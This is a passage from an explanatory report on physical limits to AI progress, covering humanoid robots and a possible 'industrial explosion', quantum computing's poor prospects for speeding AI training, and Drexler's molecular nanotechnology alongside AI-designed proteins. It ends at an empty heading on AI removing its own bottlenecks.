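Remote control can show whether a robot's body or its software is limiting it. If a person can do a task well by controlling the robot, its body is good enough for that task and the software is the limit. If even a skilled operator fails, the robot needs better hands or sensors.

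For now, software, hands and reliability seem to limit humanoid robots more than batteries or motors do, at least in factories where robots can swap batteries. Batteries would matter more if robots became skilled enough for long days of heavy work outdoors.

### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all the work of making robots, each generation could help build a larger one. Supporters of this idea call the result an "industrial explosion", by analogy with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. In the 2025 version of the argument, the industrial explosion would start later and run more slowly than the intelligence explosion.

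One argument is that robots improve more slowly than the technology behind AI. It assumes that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that robot technology takes one to four years to double. The other argument is that a company can copy software almost instantly but needs factories, machines and materials to build robots.

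The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. By one estimate, with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour to direct the work, the first doublings would take about a year each. American factories produce goods worth about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year. If all that output went into new factories and machines, the stock of factories and machines would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make them two to four times as productive, which would shorten the doubling time to between six months and a year.

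Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. According to the argument, the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If it took three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. Robots would multiply 512-fold in just over five years, compared with nine years at a constant rate. The argument's estimate of the eventual limit, a doubling every few weeks or days, is based on an analogy with how fast rats and fruit flies reproduce.

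Forethought, the research group behind the argument, later used data on how industries supply one another to reach a similar figure of about one doubling a year. Both estimates assume that AI can already do the physical work. In support, AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. That is less convincing if the problem is robots' hands and durability, because a smarter model can't make up for poor touch sensors or a failed motor.

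Production of humanoids alone could double more than once a year for a while. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories run by people could plausibly make 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. Output would then have doubled every seven or eight months since 2025. Doubling the whole industrial economy every year would be much harder, because it couldn't take workers, buildings and materials from larger industries as a small industry can.

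Cotra and Lee debate when AI could sustain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's doubts come partly from how slowly simpler robots have spread. Six years ago he thought Starship's delivery robots were about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough, but they are still not that common. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits slowed them down. He also expects specialised machines to do most of a job while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine or fixing it. Those remaining tasks would be scattered across mines, forests and crawl spaces all over the world.

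Wear could also slow an industrial explosion directly. Without wear, a robot population that doubles every year grows continuously at about 69% a year. If robots last two years on average, about half wear out each year, which cuts growth to 19% a year and lengthens the doubling time to 3.6 years. If they last less than about a year and five months, the number of robots shrinks.

Lee expects that once a robot with all the necessary abilities exists, it will take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. This is less pessimistic than his overall forecast suggests. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes about ten doublings, or ten years if the number doubles every year. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when a capable and durable robot will exist, and whether growth would speed up after that.

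Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the physical jobs that slow production, and that more capable models will learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Both Cotra and Lee would watch how quickly humanoid robots improve and how many companies build. Lee says rapid growth in cheap, reliable humanoids would change his mind, even if they had poor hands, because people could redesign machines to suit the robots.

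## Quantum computing and the cost of training AI

Quantum computers could speed up AI by doing part of the calculation in training, which would reduce the need for AI chips, or by simulating materials, which would help engineers improve chips and batteries. AI developers don't rely on them for either purpose today, so slow progress in quantum computing isn't holding AI back. Quantum computers could speed AI up only if they outperform ordinary processors at work that AI developers need.

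### What a quantum computer can do faster

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum equivalent, can be in a combination of both, with a number called an amplitude for each. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Sixty qubits have about 10¹⁸ amplitudes, and a single operation can change all of them.

Measuring n qubits gives only n ordinary bits. The result is random, though a result with a larger amplitude is more likely, so a quantum computer cannot try every answer and report the best one. A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems.

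The size of the speedup also varies. Grover's algorithm searches an unsorted list of N items in about √N steps, while an ordinary computer takes N. This is a quadratic speedup. With an exponential speedup, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of N. If N is a million, a quadratic speedup cuts the number of steps to roughly 1,000 and an exponential one to roughly 20. Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers and could break common encryption, is exponentially faster than the best known classical methods.

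### Building a reliable qubit

Heat, vibration and stray fields easily disturb qubits, and good machines still make an error in roughly one of every 1,000 operations on a pair of qubits. Engineers can spread the information of one logical qubit across many physical ones and check them repeatedly for errors. Eisert and Preskill (2025), in *Mind the gaps*, give an approximate formula for the surface code, a leading method:

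logical error rate = 0.1 × (physical error rate / 0.01)^((d + 1)/2).

A code of distance d can correct (d − 1)/2 errors at once. If physical qubits fail once in 1,000 operations, a distance of 19 gives a logical error rate of 0.1 × 0.1¹⁰, or one error in 100 billion operations. Each logical qubit then takes about 1,000 physical qubits, including those that check for errors, so a machine with 1,000 logical qubits needs about a million physical ones. If physical qubits fail more than once in 100 operations, adding more of them raises the logical error rate.

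### The best machines of late 2026

Quantinuum's Helios, a machine with 98 qubits made of charged barium atoms, holds the record for error correction. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored a logical qubit on it at code distances of 3, 5 and 7. Each increase in distance cut errors about twelvefold, down to five per million rounds of checking. Google's Willow chip had an error rate of 772 per million in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

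The Helios figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that. The experiment used 73 of the machine's qubits to store one logical qubit. Storage is also easier than calculation. Simple operations on two logical qubits, at distance 5, went wrong about seven times in 100,000.

In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago used 70 logical qubits to run a calculation that leading classical methods could not finish in a practical time. It took about 15 minutes and included 2,415 operations on pairs of logical qubits. The researchers chose a problem that is hard for ordinary computers and whose result they could check, rather than one with a practical use.

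In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) ran the same test, without error correction, on several leading machines. They also estimated what a machine would need to solve either of two well-known problems in five days: breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key, or calculating an energy level of FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia.

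| Machine or problem | Size of calculation (operations) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Helios | 1,504 | 303 |
| Willow | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 204 | 310,000 |
| Needed for the encryption key | 250 million | 5,700 |
| Needed for FeMoco | 340 million | 800 |

The machines are already fast enough or nearly fast enough for these problems, but the calculations they can run are about 100,000 times too small. With error correction, Helios ran only 40 operations on four logical qubits, though Proctor and colleagues chose the error-correcting code for its simplicity rather than its performance. If machines without error correction kept improving at their past rate, they would be able to run large enough calculations between 2050 and 2070.

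Better error correction could bring that forward. Quantinuum plans to build a fully error-corrected machine, Apollo, by 2029. The company projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with one error in a trillion operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). The FeMoco calculation, however, needs more than 1,400 logical qubits.

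### Where a square-root speedup starts to pay

Even a perfectly reliable quantum computer would take far longer than an AI chip to perform each step. It would finish first only on problems above a certain size, called the crossover point, where needing fewer steps makes up for the slower speed of each one. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) estimated this point in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* by comparing how much computing a dollar per second buys on each kind of machine.

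IBM charged $1.60 a second for a 27-qubit processor. A superconducting machine can take about 2 million steps a second, but error correction slows it about a hundredfold, to 20,000. Several qubits can work at once, so a dollar a second buys roughly 10⁵ logical operations a second. The same money rents about a thousand H100 processors, which perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second in total. A dollar therefore buys about 10¹³ times as many operations on H100s as on a quantum computer.

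If an ordinary computer takes x steps and a quantum computer takes √x, they finish together when

10¹³ × √x = x, so √x = 10¹³ and x = 10²⁶.

A problem of that size would take either machine about three years and cost about $100 million. With an exponential speedup and the same slowdown, the two machines take equal time when 10¹³ × log₂x = x, so x is about 5 × 10¹⁴. The largest text training sets contain about 10¹³ tokens.

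Gundlach and colleagues then projected trends in quantum and classical hardware, allowing at most a month for each calculation. Their results depend heavily on the type of algorithm.

| Task in AI | Ordinary steps | Quantum steps | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar items in a data set | n | log n | Promising, if quantum memory works and the data form clear groups |
| Searching for the best training settings | n | √n | Pays only above 10²⁴ combinations |
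| Choosing actions in reinforcement learning | n | √n | Pays only above 10²⁰ choices |
| Multiplying large matrices | n³ | n² | After 2050 in almost every scenario |
| Comparing all tokens in a text (attention) | n² | n^1.5 | No practical benefit |

The largest search for training settings that the researchers knew of tried several hundred combinations. Matrix multiplication matters most because it makes up nearly all the work of training. If a quantum computer's operations are 10¹³ times slower than a conventional computer's, it is faster overall only when the matrices are more than 10¹³ numbers wide, while those in Meta's Llama 3 are about 16,000 wide.

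These forecasts assume that current trends in superconducting machines continue, and they ignore the constant factors in each algorithm's running time. Gundlach and colleagues varied those factors by up to 10,000 and found that the forecast for matrix multiplication hardly changed. Much faster quantum operations could change it, but the record-breaking Helios doesn't have them. It uses charged atoms, and such machines are more accurate than superconducting ones but much slower.

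Better algorithms could also help. Researchers from Harvard, Anthropic and the quantum company QuEra used language models to redesign eight quantum procedures, which reduced their combined use of qubits and time by factors of 4 to more than 9,100, according to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*. But even if the slowdown fell 10,000-fold, to 10⁹, the crossover for a square-root speedup would still be 10¹⁸.

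*Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the date when quantum search becomes worthwhile depends heavily on such assumptions, while the date for factoring does not. Eisert and Preskill expect that Grover's speedup will probably not be valuable for many decades.

### Getting data in and answers out

Exponential speedups have a much lower crossover point, but they are limited by the time it takes to load the training data. The data sit in ordinary storage, and reading N items one at a time takes N steps. An algorithm that then needs only log N steps saves little, because loading the data may already have taken as long as an ordinary calculation would.

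Many proposals therefore assume quantum random access memory (QRAM), which could look up all the items at once and return them in combination. The best-known design is a tree of switches, only a few of which are activated in each lookup. But the tree needs about as many switches as there are items, and correcting errors in all of them would again take time proportional to N. Without error correction, such a memory may hold at most about 2⁴⁰ (10¹²) items, which is several hundred times below the crossover for an exponential speedup at today's slowdown.

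Reading the answer is also difficult. A quantum computer can solve a huge set of equations and hold the solution in its amplitudes, but a measurement reveals only a little of the solution and destroys the rest. These methods work best when the user wants a short answer, such as an average, but training a language model has to produce billions of separate parameters.

Some apparent exponential speedups have disappeared. In 2019 Ewin Tang published an ordinary algorithm for recommending products that came close to the speed of a quantum algorithm many had thought exponentially faster than any ordinary one. Researchers have since done the same for several other quantum methods in machine learning.

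### The cost of a complete training run

*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko et al., 2026) estimates the total runtime of a proposed method for training neural networks exponentially faster. Ordinary training repeatedly calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would affect the model's error, and then adjusts the parameters slightly. The proposed method approximates many of these adjustments as one very large set of linear equations, which a quantum computer would solve.

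Wolf and colleagues considered 100 training steps and added the costs in stages. The table gives their results for the case with only 100 nonzero parameters.

| Costs included | Crossover model size | Crossover time |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | 10³ parameters | 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) |
| Also loading the input and reading the answer | 10⁶ parameters | 10¹⁹ seconds |
| Also calculating the gradient, compared with ordinary training | 10²¹ parameters | More than 10²⁰ seconds |

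They put the crossover for the full process above 10²⁰ parameters and 10¹⁹ seconds. That is more than 100 million times the parameter count of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and more than 20 times the age of the universe.

Reading the answer adds so much time because each measurement destroys the solution. Finding 100 parameters to within 1% takes about 100³/0.01², or 10¹⁰, complete runs. The gradient is a more lasting problem because an ordinary computer must still calculate it once, which takes time proportional to the number of parameters. Ordinary training calculates it 100 times over the same 100 steps, so the quantum method can never be more than about 100 times faster, however large the model.

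Several assumptions favour the quantum computer. Each resource-intensive logical operation takes only 10 nanoseconds, thousands of times less than in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. The ordinary processor performs only 10⁹ operations a second, about a million times fewer than an H100, and a faster one would push the crossover to larger models. Training also has to be so stable that small errors always shrink, which is unusual for real networks. Almost all the parameters must be zero, and if even a tenth are not, the full method never overtakes ordinary training.

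Other assumptions put quantum computing at a disadvantage. Wolf and colleagues used an older quantum algorithm because it was the only one with a published estimate of all the resources it needs. They also assumed that one quantum computer would do all the work, although the 10¹⁰ runs are independent and could in principle be divided among many.

The estimate is for an image-recognition network, and different assumptions could change its results by many orders of magnitude. Removing the computational burden of the gradient would require a network whose gradients follow a simple rule that the quantum computer could compute on its own, rather than just a faster quantum computer.

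### A proof about memory

The best theoretical result in favour of quantum machine learning concerns memory rather than speed. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) proves that a small quantum computer can do some tasks that would require an exponentially larger ordinary machine.

One of these tasks is classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. A simple program learns a weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words in a review and checks whether the total is above or below zero. If there are D possible words, the number of qubits a quantum computer needs grows only as a power of log D. An ordinary computer with less than about D^0.99 units of memory cannot, in general, do the same job from the same number of examples. Zhao and colleagues proved similar results for solving linear equations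 and for finding the main pattern in a large data set.

Their method doesn't need QRAM. The computer uses each example once to make a small change to its qubits, then discards it. Suppose it has to reverse the sign of some of N amplitudes using M random examples. Each time an example points to one of those amplitudes, the computer rotates that amplitude by an angle of πN/M. Each amplitude comes up about M/N times, so the rotations add up to about π, which reverses the sign. The error is roughly proportional to N/M, so more examples make the result more accurate. An algorithm that accesses the data Q times needs Q² times as many examples as one that accesses it once.

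The proof is unusually strong because it relies only on quantum mechanics, whereas the case for quantum factoring assumes that nobody will find a fast method for ordinary computers. Zhao and colleagues also estimated the memory needed to analyse film reviews and data on gene activity in cells. Fewer than 60 logical qubits matched the accuracy of ordinary methods that stored 10,000 to a million times as many numbers. But they obtained these results from simulations on ordinary computers and did not compare them with the best specialised method for each data set.

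The result does not yet make language models cheaper to train, mainly because the time needed to load the data still grows in proportion to the amount of data. At 20,000 logical steps a second, even one step for each of 10¹³ tokens would take about 16 years. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory may be faster.

Another limitation is that the method saves memory for storing training text, while AI companies are short of HBM, which holds the model. Training text of 10¹³ tokens takes up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard disks. The proof covers tasks with a compact answer, and it doesn't show how to fit billions of independent parameters into a few qubits. The method may be more useful for telescopes and particle colliders, which can produce more data than scientists can keep.

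John Preskill, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, co-wrote both this proof and the earlier, more cautious *Mind the gaps*. *Mind the gaps* called the potential for a useful quantum advantage in complete machine-learning tasks largely unknown. The proof answers part of that question for memory, but not for the time or cost of training.

### Simulating materials for chips and batteries

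Quantum computers are better suited to simulating electrons, which obey the same quantum rules as qubits. On an ordinary computer, the memory needed to describe interacting electrons exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. In principle, a quantum computer could calculate the properties of a battery electrode or a magnet before anyone made it.

For many materials, ordinary computers already do this well enough. They use approximations such as density functional theory, which uses more than 30% of computing time at one American government facility, according to Eisert and Preskill. These approximations often fail for strongly correlated materials, whose electrons influence one another too much to treat separately. Holzmann (2026) argues in *From Promise to Practice* that quantum computers could contribute most to the study of these materials, and gives catalysts, superconductors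 and magnetic materials as examples. Silicon is not strongly correlated, so the benefit for today's transistors would probably be small. Some battery electrodes, which contain metals such as nickel and cobalt, may be better candidates. A strong magnet without rare earths would help robot makers.

There is good theoretical evidence that a large quantum computer could simulate such materials, but little evidence that this would lead to better products. Holzmann, a quantum chemist who spent several years looking for industrial uses, says that no clear industrial impact has emerged. Many companies design materials with simpler models, which are quick and reliable and don't calculate the behaviour of electrons at all.

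A simulation is also only a small part of developing a material. The FeMoco target is to calculate one energy level of one molecule in five days. At that rate, one machine would need almost 14 years to examine 1,000 candidates. Engineers would then have to make the best ones and learn to manufacture them, which has already taken years for solid-state batteries.

A few accurate simulations could still be valuable training data for AI models that predict materials' properties. Eisert and Preskill note that such data are scarce for strongly correlated materials. An AI model could then screen the other candidate materials much faster than the quantum computer could. But even if Apollo arrives on time in 2029, quantum simulation is unlikely to improve the chips or batteries that AI companies can buy before the mid-2030s.

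## Molecular nanotechnology, once expected to come before advanced AI

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to make products using machines that place molecules with atomic precision. Its best-known advocate, the engineer K. Eric Drexler, expected it to produce far better computers than chipmaking could, and some forecasters thought these computers would lead to advanced AI. Instead, AI advanced on conventional chips. Scientists now use AI to design proteins, a task Drexler had proposed as the first step towards molecular machines.

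### Neither nanomaterials nor chipmaking

Molecular nanotechnology would build products up from small molecules, holding each one in position until it bonds to the growing product. Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology is made differently. Nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes, get useful properties from their small size, but manufacturers make them in bulk without controlling where each atom goes. Chipmakers control their patterns closely, but they carve them into a large crystal, and the edges of the features are uneven by an atom or more.

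Drexler's designs changed over the years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that reviewed the field in 2015, distinguishes the tiny mobile "assemblers" of his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* from the factories of fixed machinery in *Nanosystems* (1992). Drexler considers his analysis of the factories more certain.

*Nanosystems* describes devices that each perform more than a million operations a second, and a factory that builds a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. At a million operations a second, each adding one atom, a single device would need more than a trillion years, so the factory needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once. Nobody could build that many one by one, so Drexler proposed that the machinery would make more machinery, doubling in under 10,000 seconds. A gram of it would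 become a tonne in 20 doublings, or less than two and a half days, while the robot factories discussed earlier would take about a year to double once.

### The route through proteins

*Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) proposed borrowing the methods living cells use to build with atomic precision. Bacteria will make a new protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a definite shape, if scientists give them a gene for it. Proteins with matching surfaces then stick together unaided. More than 50 proteins do this to form a ribosome, the structure that makes proteins in cells. Under Drexler's proposal, engineers would design proteins that assemble into a machine for holding reactive molecules in place. That machine would make parts for a second generation of machines, built from stiffer materials, that could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

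At the time, chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler argued that engineers didn't need to, because they could choose proteins that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids, with 20 choices at each position, has 20¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰⁰, possible sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. Natural proteins are harder to predict because evolution keeps any protein that folds well enough to work, even if it is barely stable.

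By 1988 he had some support for this. Chemists had designed a small protein, alpha-4, from scratch, and unfolding it took 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size.

The 1981 paper also described two uses that later writers connected with AI. The first was computing, where Drexler estimated that a cube 0.1 micrometres wide could store a bit or perform a logic operation, so a cubic centimetre could hold 10¹⁵ such elements. The second was examining a frozen brain by removing and recording one thin layer at a time. Drexler wanted to repair tissue damaged by freezing, but a complete enough record might also let someone simulate the brain on a computer, which would produce an AI without anyone having to understand how intelligence works.

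### What the forecasters expected, and when

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined AI hardware that copied the brain's structure and ran about a million times faster. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that tiny robots in the bloodstream would scan the brain from inside, which would help researchers reproduce its methods.

Drexler was often reluctant to give dates. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter from a 1991 book he co-wrote, calls the timetable "unpredictable" and leaves open whether the technology will take ten, fifty or a hundred years. *It's a small, small world* (Regis, 1995) describes a Senate hearing on 26 June 1992 at which Senator Al Gore asked Drexler what to expect by 2010 if the field got the kind of support biotechnology had received. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a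 research programme would progress.

He was more definite in *Wired* a year later. In that forecast, from Elon University's collection of predictions, he wrote that with molecule-sized devices "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket". The table also includes a guess by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the plan of the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that wanted to build with diamond.

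| Made in | Forecaster | What would arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Drexler | Computers with molecule-sized devices | "around 2015" |
| 1995 | Drexler, as reported by Yudkowsky | Molecular nanotechnology | About 2015 |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 at the latest |
| 2000s | Nanofactory Collaboration | Nanofactories on the market | By 2030 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Brain scanning from inside | The 2020s |

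The 1993 forecast extended existing trends in miniaturisation and did not depend on new funding. Gore's question was conditional on new funding, and that condition was never met. Open Philanthropy found that the American government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion in 2015 but no focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing. The missed dates are therefore weaker evidence about what a well-funded programme could have done.

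### Why AI did not have to wait

The fastest supercomputer of mid-1993 performed about 60 billion operations a second, so a million of them would perform 6 × 10¹⁶. Matching that takes about 27 of Nvidia's B200 processors, which appeared almost a decade after 2015. Together they draw 27 kilowatts, far too much for a pocket-sized computer, and they use lower-precision numbers than the supercomputer did.

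Chipmakers reached one of the densities in the 1981 paper by shrinking ordinary transistors. A single layer of Drexler's cubes would hold 10 billion elements per square centimetre, about as many as the transistors in the same area of Nvidia's H100. The match is rough, because a logic gate needs several transistors. But Drexler wanted to stack 100,000 layers in each centimetre of height. AI developers did not need such stacking because they could connect thousands of flat chips with cables, and their models learned from text rather than from a scanned brain.

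Molecular computers would still be useful if anyone could build them. *Nanosystems* projects 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt. If one instruction counts as one 16-bit operation, that is about 7,000 times the H100's efficiency and 35 times the ceiling Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips. The logic gates it describes would release less than 10⁻²¹ joules per switch, which is below Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, so they would have to avoid erasing information at most steps.

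Brain scanning has progressed too, but with electron microscopes. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so a scan at the same resolution would take up about 1.7 million petabytes. Even a scan of the whole brain would not directly show how each connection behaves, and a working simulation would need that information.

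### The trouble with diamond

The assembler that Drexler proposed in 1986 resembles an industrial robot. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, explains that it holds reactive molecules and controls where and when they react. The assembler needs stiff parts because heat makes molecules shake, and a flexible arm would often miss its target. Diamond is one of the stiffest materials known, so Freitas and Merkle made it the focus of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which they started in the early 2000s.

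Merkle and Drexler designed bearings and a robot arm on a computer. EFF's *Nanotech engines of hyperbole*, a magazine article from the 1990s, reported that sceptical chemists had to admit such parts would work if somebody could push the atoms into place. But a simulation showing that a finished part is stable does not show how to make it.

In 2004 Freitas, Merkle and colleagues simulated a single step of the manufacturing process, in which a tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. The tool was a small cage of carbon atoms with two germanium atoms at its tip. A tool this small holds its load with chemical bonds, which must be broken to release it.

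Bonding the carbon pair to the surface released about 3 electronvolts of energy, so it should happen readily. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply by force. But the pair could come away with the tool, which took less energy than leaving it behind. In the first simulations, the germanium tool left the pair on the surface in one attempt out of five, and a silicon version never did. In a later simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. The tools could also fuse with each other or pick up hydrogen atoms, either of which would ruin them.

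Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, called this kind of difficulty the "sticky fingers" problem. He also raised a "fat fingers" problem, arguing that because a machine's fingers are themselves made of atoms, not enough of them can fit around a reaction. In Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. They would guide whole molecules into position and let ordinary chemistry form the bonds, as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make.

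Drexler's answer weakens the "fat fingers" objection more than the "sticky fingers" one, because a tool that holds a whole molecule must still release it. He had accepted in 1981 that protein machines would need water, and he relied on the second generation of machines to escape that limit. Richard Jones, a physicist who otherwise prefers the protein route, doubts that soft machines could build hard ones.

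Only one experimental team joined the Nanofactory Collaboration, that of Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had publicly criticised the idea. His group started work on diamond in 2008, but after ten months it had only a few blurred images of the surface. The microscope scans the surface with a very sharp tip, which often loses its shape. On silicon, the researchers could repair the tip by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. They switched to silicon and flipped pairs of atoms on its surface by mechanical force.

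The collaboration faded in the early 2010s without placing even one pair of carbon atoms on diamond. IBM researchers had written the company's initials with xenon atoms in 1989, but in 2023 Moriarty said nobody had yet used this kind of microscope to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

### What ribosomes prove

Ribosomes show that some atomically precise manufacturing is possible. A ribosome joins amino acids in the order specified by a genetic message, and the resulting protein can become part of another machine. Chemists have also made simple artificial versions. One British team built a molecular arm that picks up a small molecule, swings it to another position and releases it, though the arm responds to changes in acidity, not to mechanical force.

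But a bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second, roughly 50,000 times slower than the devices in *Nanosystems*. The ribosome also works in water, relies on random motion to bring in its parts, and makes only one class of material. Drexler replies to such comparisons that evolution can build only what it can reach in small steps, which is why no animal has wheels. This is a good reason not to treat biology as the limit, but it doesn't show that faster machines that operate without water would work.

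Scientific bodies have not settled the question. Open Philanthropy reports that in 2006 the US National Academies found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, though it examined the idea only briefly.

According to a July 2026 update to *Nanotechnology* (1995), a set of online notes by a former believer, molecular technology kept improving but became more "wet, stochastic and dirty" than Drexler's rigid machines. Even researchers he had inspired went in that direction.

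### AI-designed proteins

Drexler now argues, in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, that AI has removed the obstacle that held up protein design for 40 years. He cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and newer programs that generate designs. As alpha-4 showed, he was right in 1981 that design could begin before chemists had solved structure prediction. But design became much easier only after AI learned to predict structures, using decades of laboratory data on natural proteins.

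A general-purpose language model can now do some of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how GPT-6.2 wrote code to design the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five medical targets. A specialised program then chose amino acid sequences for these shapes, and other programs helped select candidates, which OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested. In separate experiments, the model proposed the sequences itself. The results below come from Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

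| What the model designed | Tested | Attached to target |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| Sequences for known proteins, target MDM2 | 88 | 75 (85%) |
| Sequences for known proteins, target VEGF-A | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Sequences for known proteins, target PD-1 | 59 | 8 (14%) |
| Sequences for three new shapes | 107 | 14 (13%) |
| New gripping loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |

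The success rates were highest where the model changed a protein that already worked, and much lower for most new designs. Of the 35 successes among the five targets in the first row, 18 were for one target. Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI's best evidence against this is that the model found two sequences differing at 44 positions for the same new shape, and both showed signs of attaching.

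Specialised programs are still better at some tasks, including predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence. Combining both abilities in one model can also make the model worse at other tasks. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) connected a language model to a structure-predicting program, and the protein training lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 77.4% to 70.3%.

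For molecular nanotechnology, a general model's flexibility may matter more than its success rate. Researchers told GPT-6.2 which two atoms bonded a small molecule to a protein and asked how the rest of the molecule would fit. They could switch to this task by changing the prompt, without retraining the model. Someone designing a protein tool to hold a reactive molecule would have to solve problems like this.

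But such a tool must do much more than attach to a target. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI*, points out that a protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does. A molecular machine would also have to move on command, hold its load in position to within about a tenth of a nanometre, and release the finished product. Drexler acknowledges that a long series of developments remains, with several more generations of materials and devices after the first protein systems. AI has removed an obstacle from the first stage of his 1981 plan, but there is little evidence yet that it has removed one from the second.

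### Could a more capable AI build it quickly?

Drexler expects design to limit progress in the later stages too, and he writes that "AI will again set the pace". If he is right, an AI that designs thousands of times faster than people could shorten decades of work to a few years.

The field's past neglect gives some support to this view. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. That is about 0.3% of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. An advanced AI could run as a million copies, search many materials besides diamond, and direct people in laboratories until it had robots to do the work. It would need only one workable route, so the failure of the diamond project is little evidence that the others would fail.

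Those who expect slow progress believe experiments will limit the pace. Even the approximate simulations that designers rely on can take days or weeks to run. Researchers then have to make the samples, maintain the instruments and find out why the last attempt failed. Jones attributes the slow progress so far mainly to the difficulty of the science. The trouble with the microscope tips in Nottingham is an example, because no calculation about carbon bonds would have revealed it.

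Suppose each round of research takes 10 days of design and 20 days of laboratory work. An AI that makes design instantaneous shortens the round from 30 days to 20, so research goes only 1.5 times as fast. A project that needs 100 rounds, each building on the last, would still take about five and a half years instead of eight. More laboratories would let the AI test more ideas in each round, but that would shorten the project only if it reduced the number of rounds needed. Better simulations could also reduce that number by ruling out bad designs before anyone makes them.

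The number of rounds also depends on whether engineers can test parts separately. Suppose a machine needs 50 different proteins, as a ribosome does, and 11% of designs work, as in OpenAI's first experiment. If engineers can test each protein alone, they need about 460 candidates. If they can test only the complete machine, the chance that all 50 designs work on the first try is about one in 10⁴⁸. An AI would have to make its designs far more reliable, or divide the machine into parts that each give a clear result when tested alone.

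Protein experiments suit a fast AI because bacteria make the proteins and a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once. There is no equally easy way to test the stiff second-generation machines, so an AI that followed Drexler's route would probably advance quickly at first and slow down when it had to switch from proteins to other materials.

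## Whether AI can remove its own bottlenecks

AI developers now use AI to write training software, design chips and search for new materials, so AI could help end the shortages that slow it down. Earlier technologies have also been used to improve themselves. Chan et al. (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of better chips, which run better tools for designing chips. Each improvement in AI could also add to the workforce that makes the next one, because a better model can do more of the research.

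### Software, chip technology and chip production

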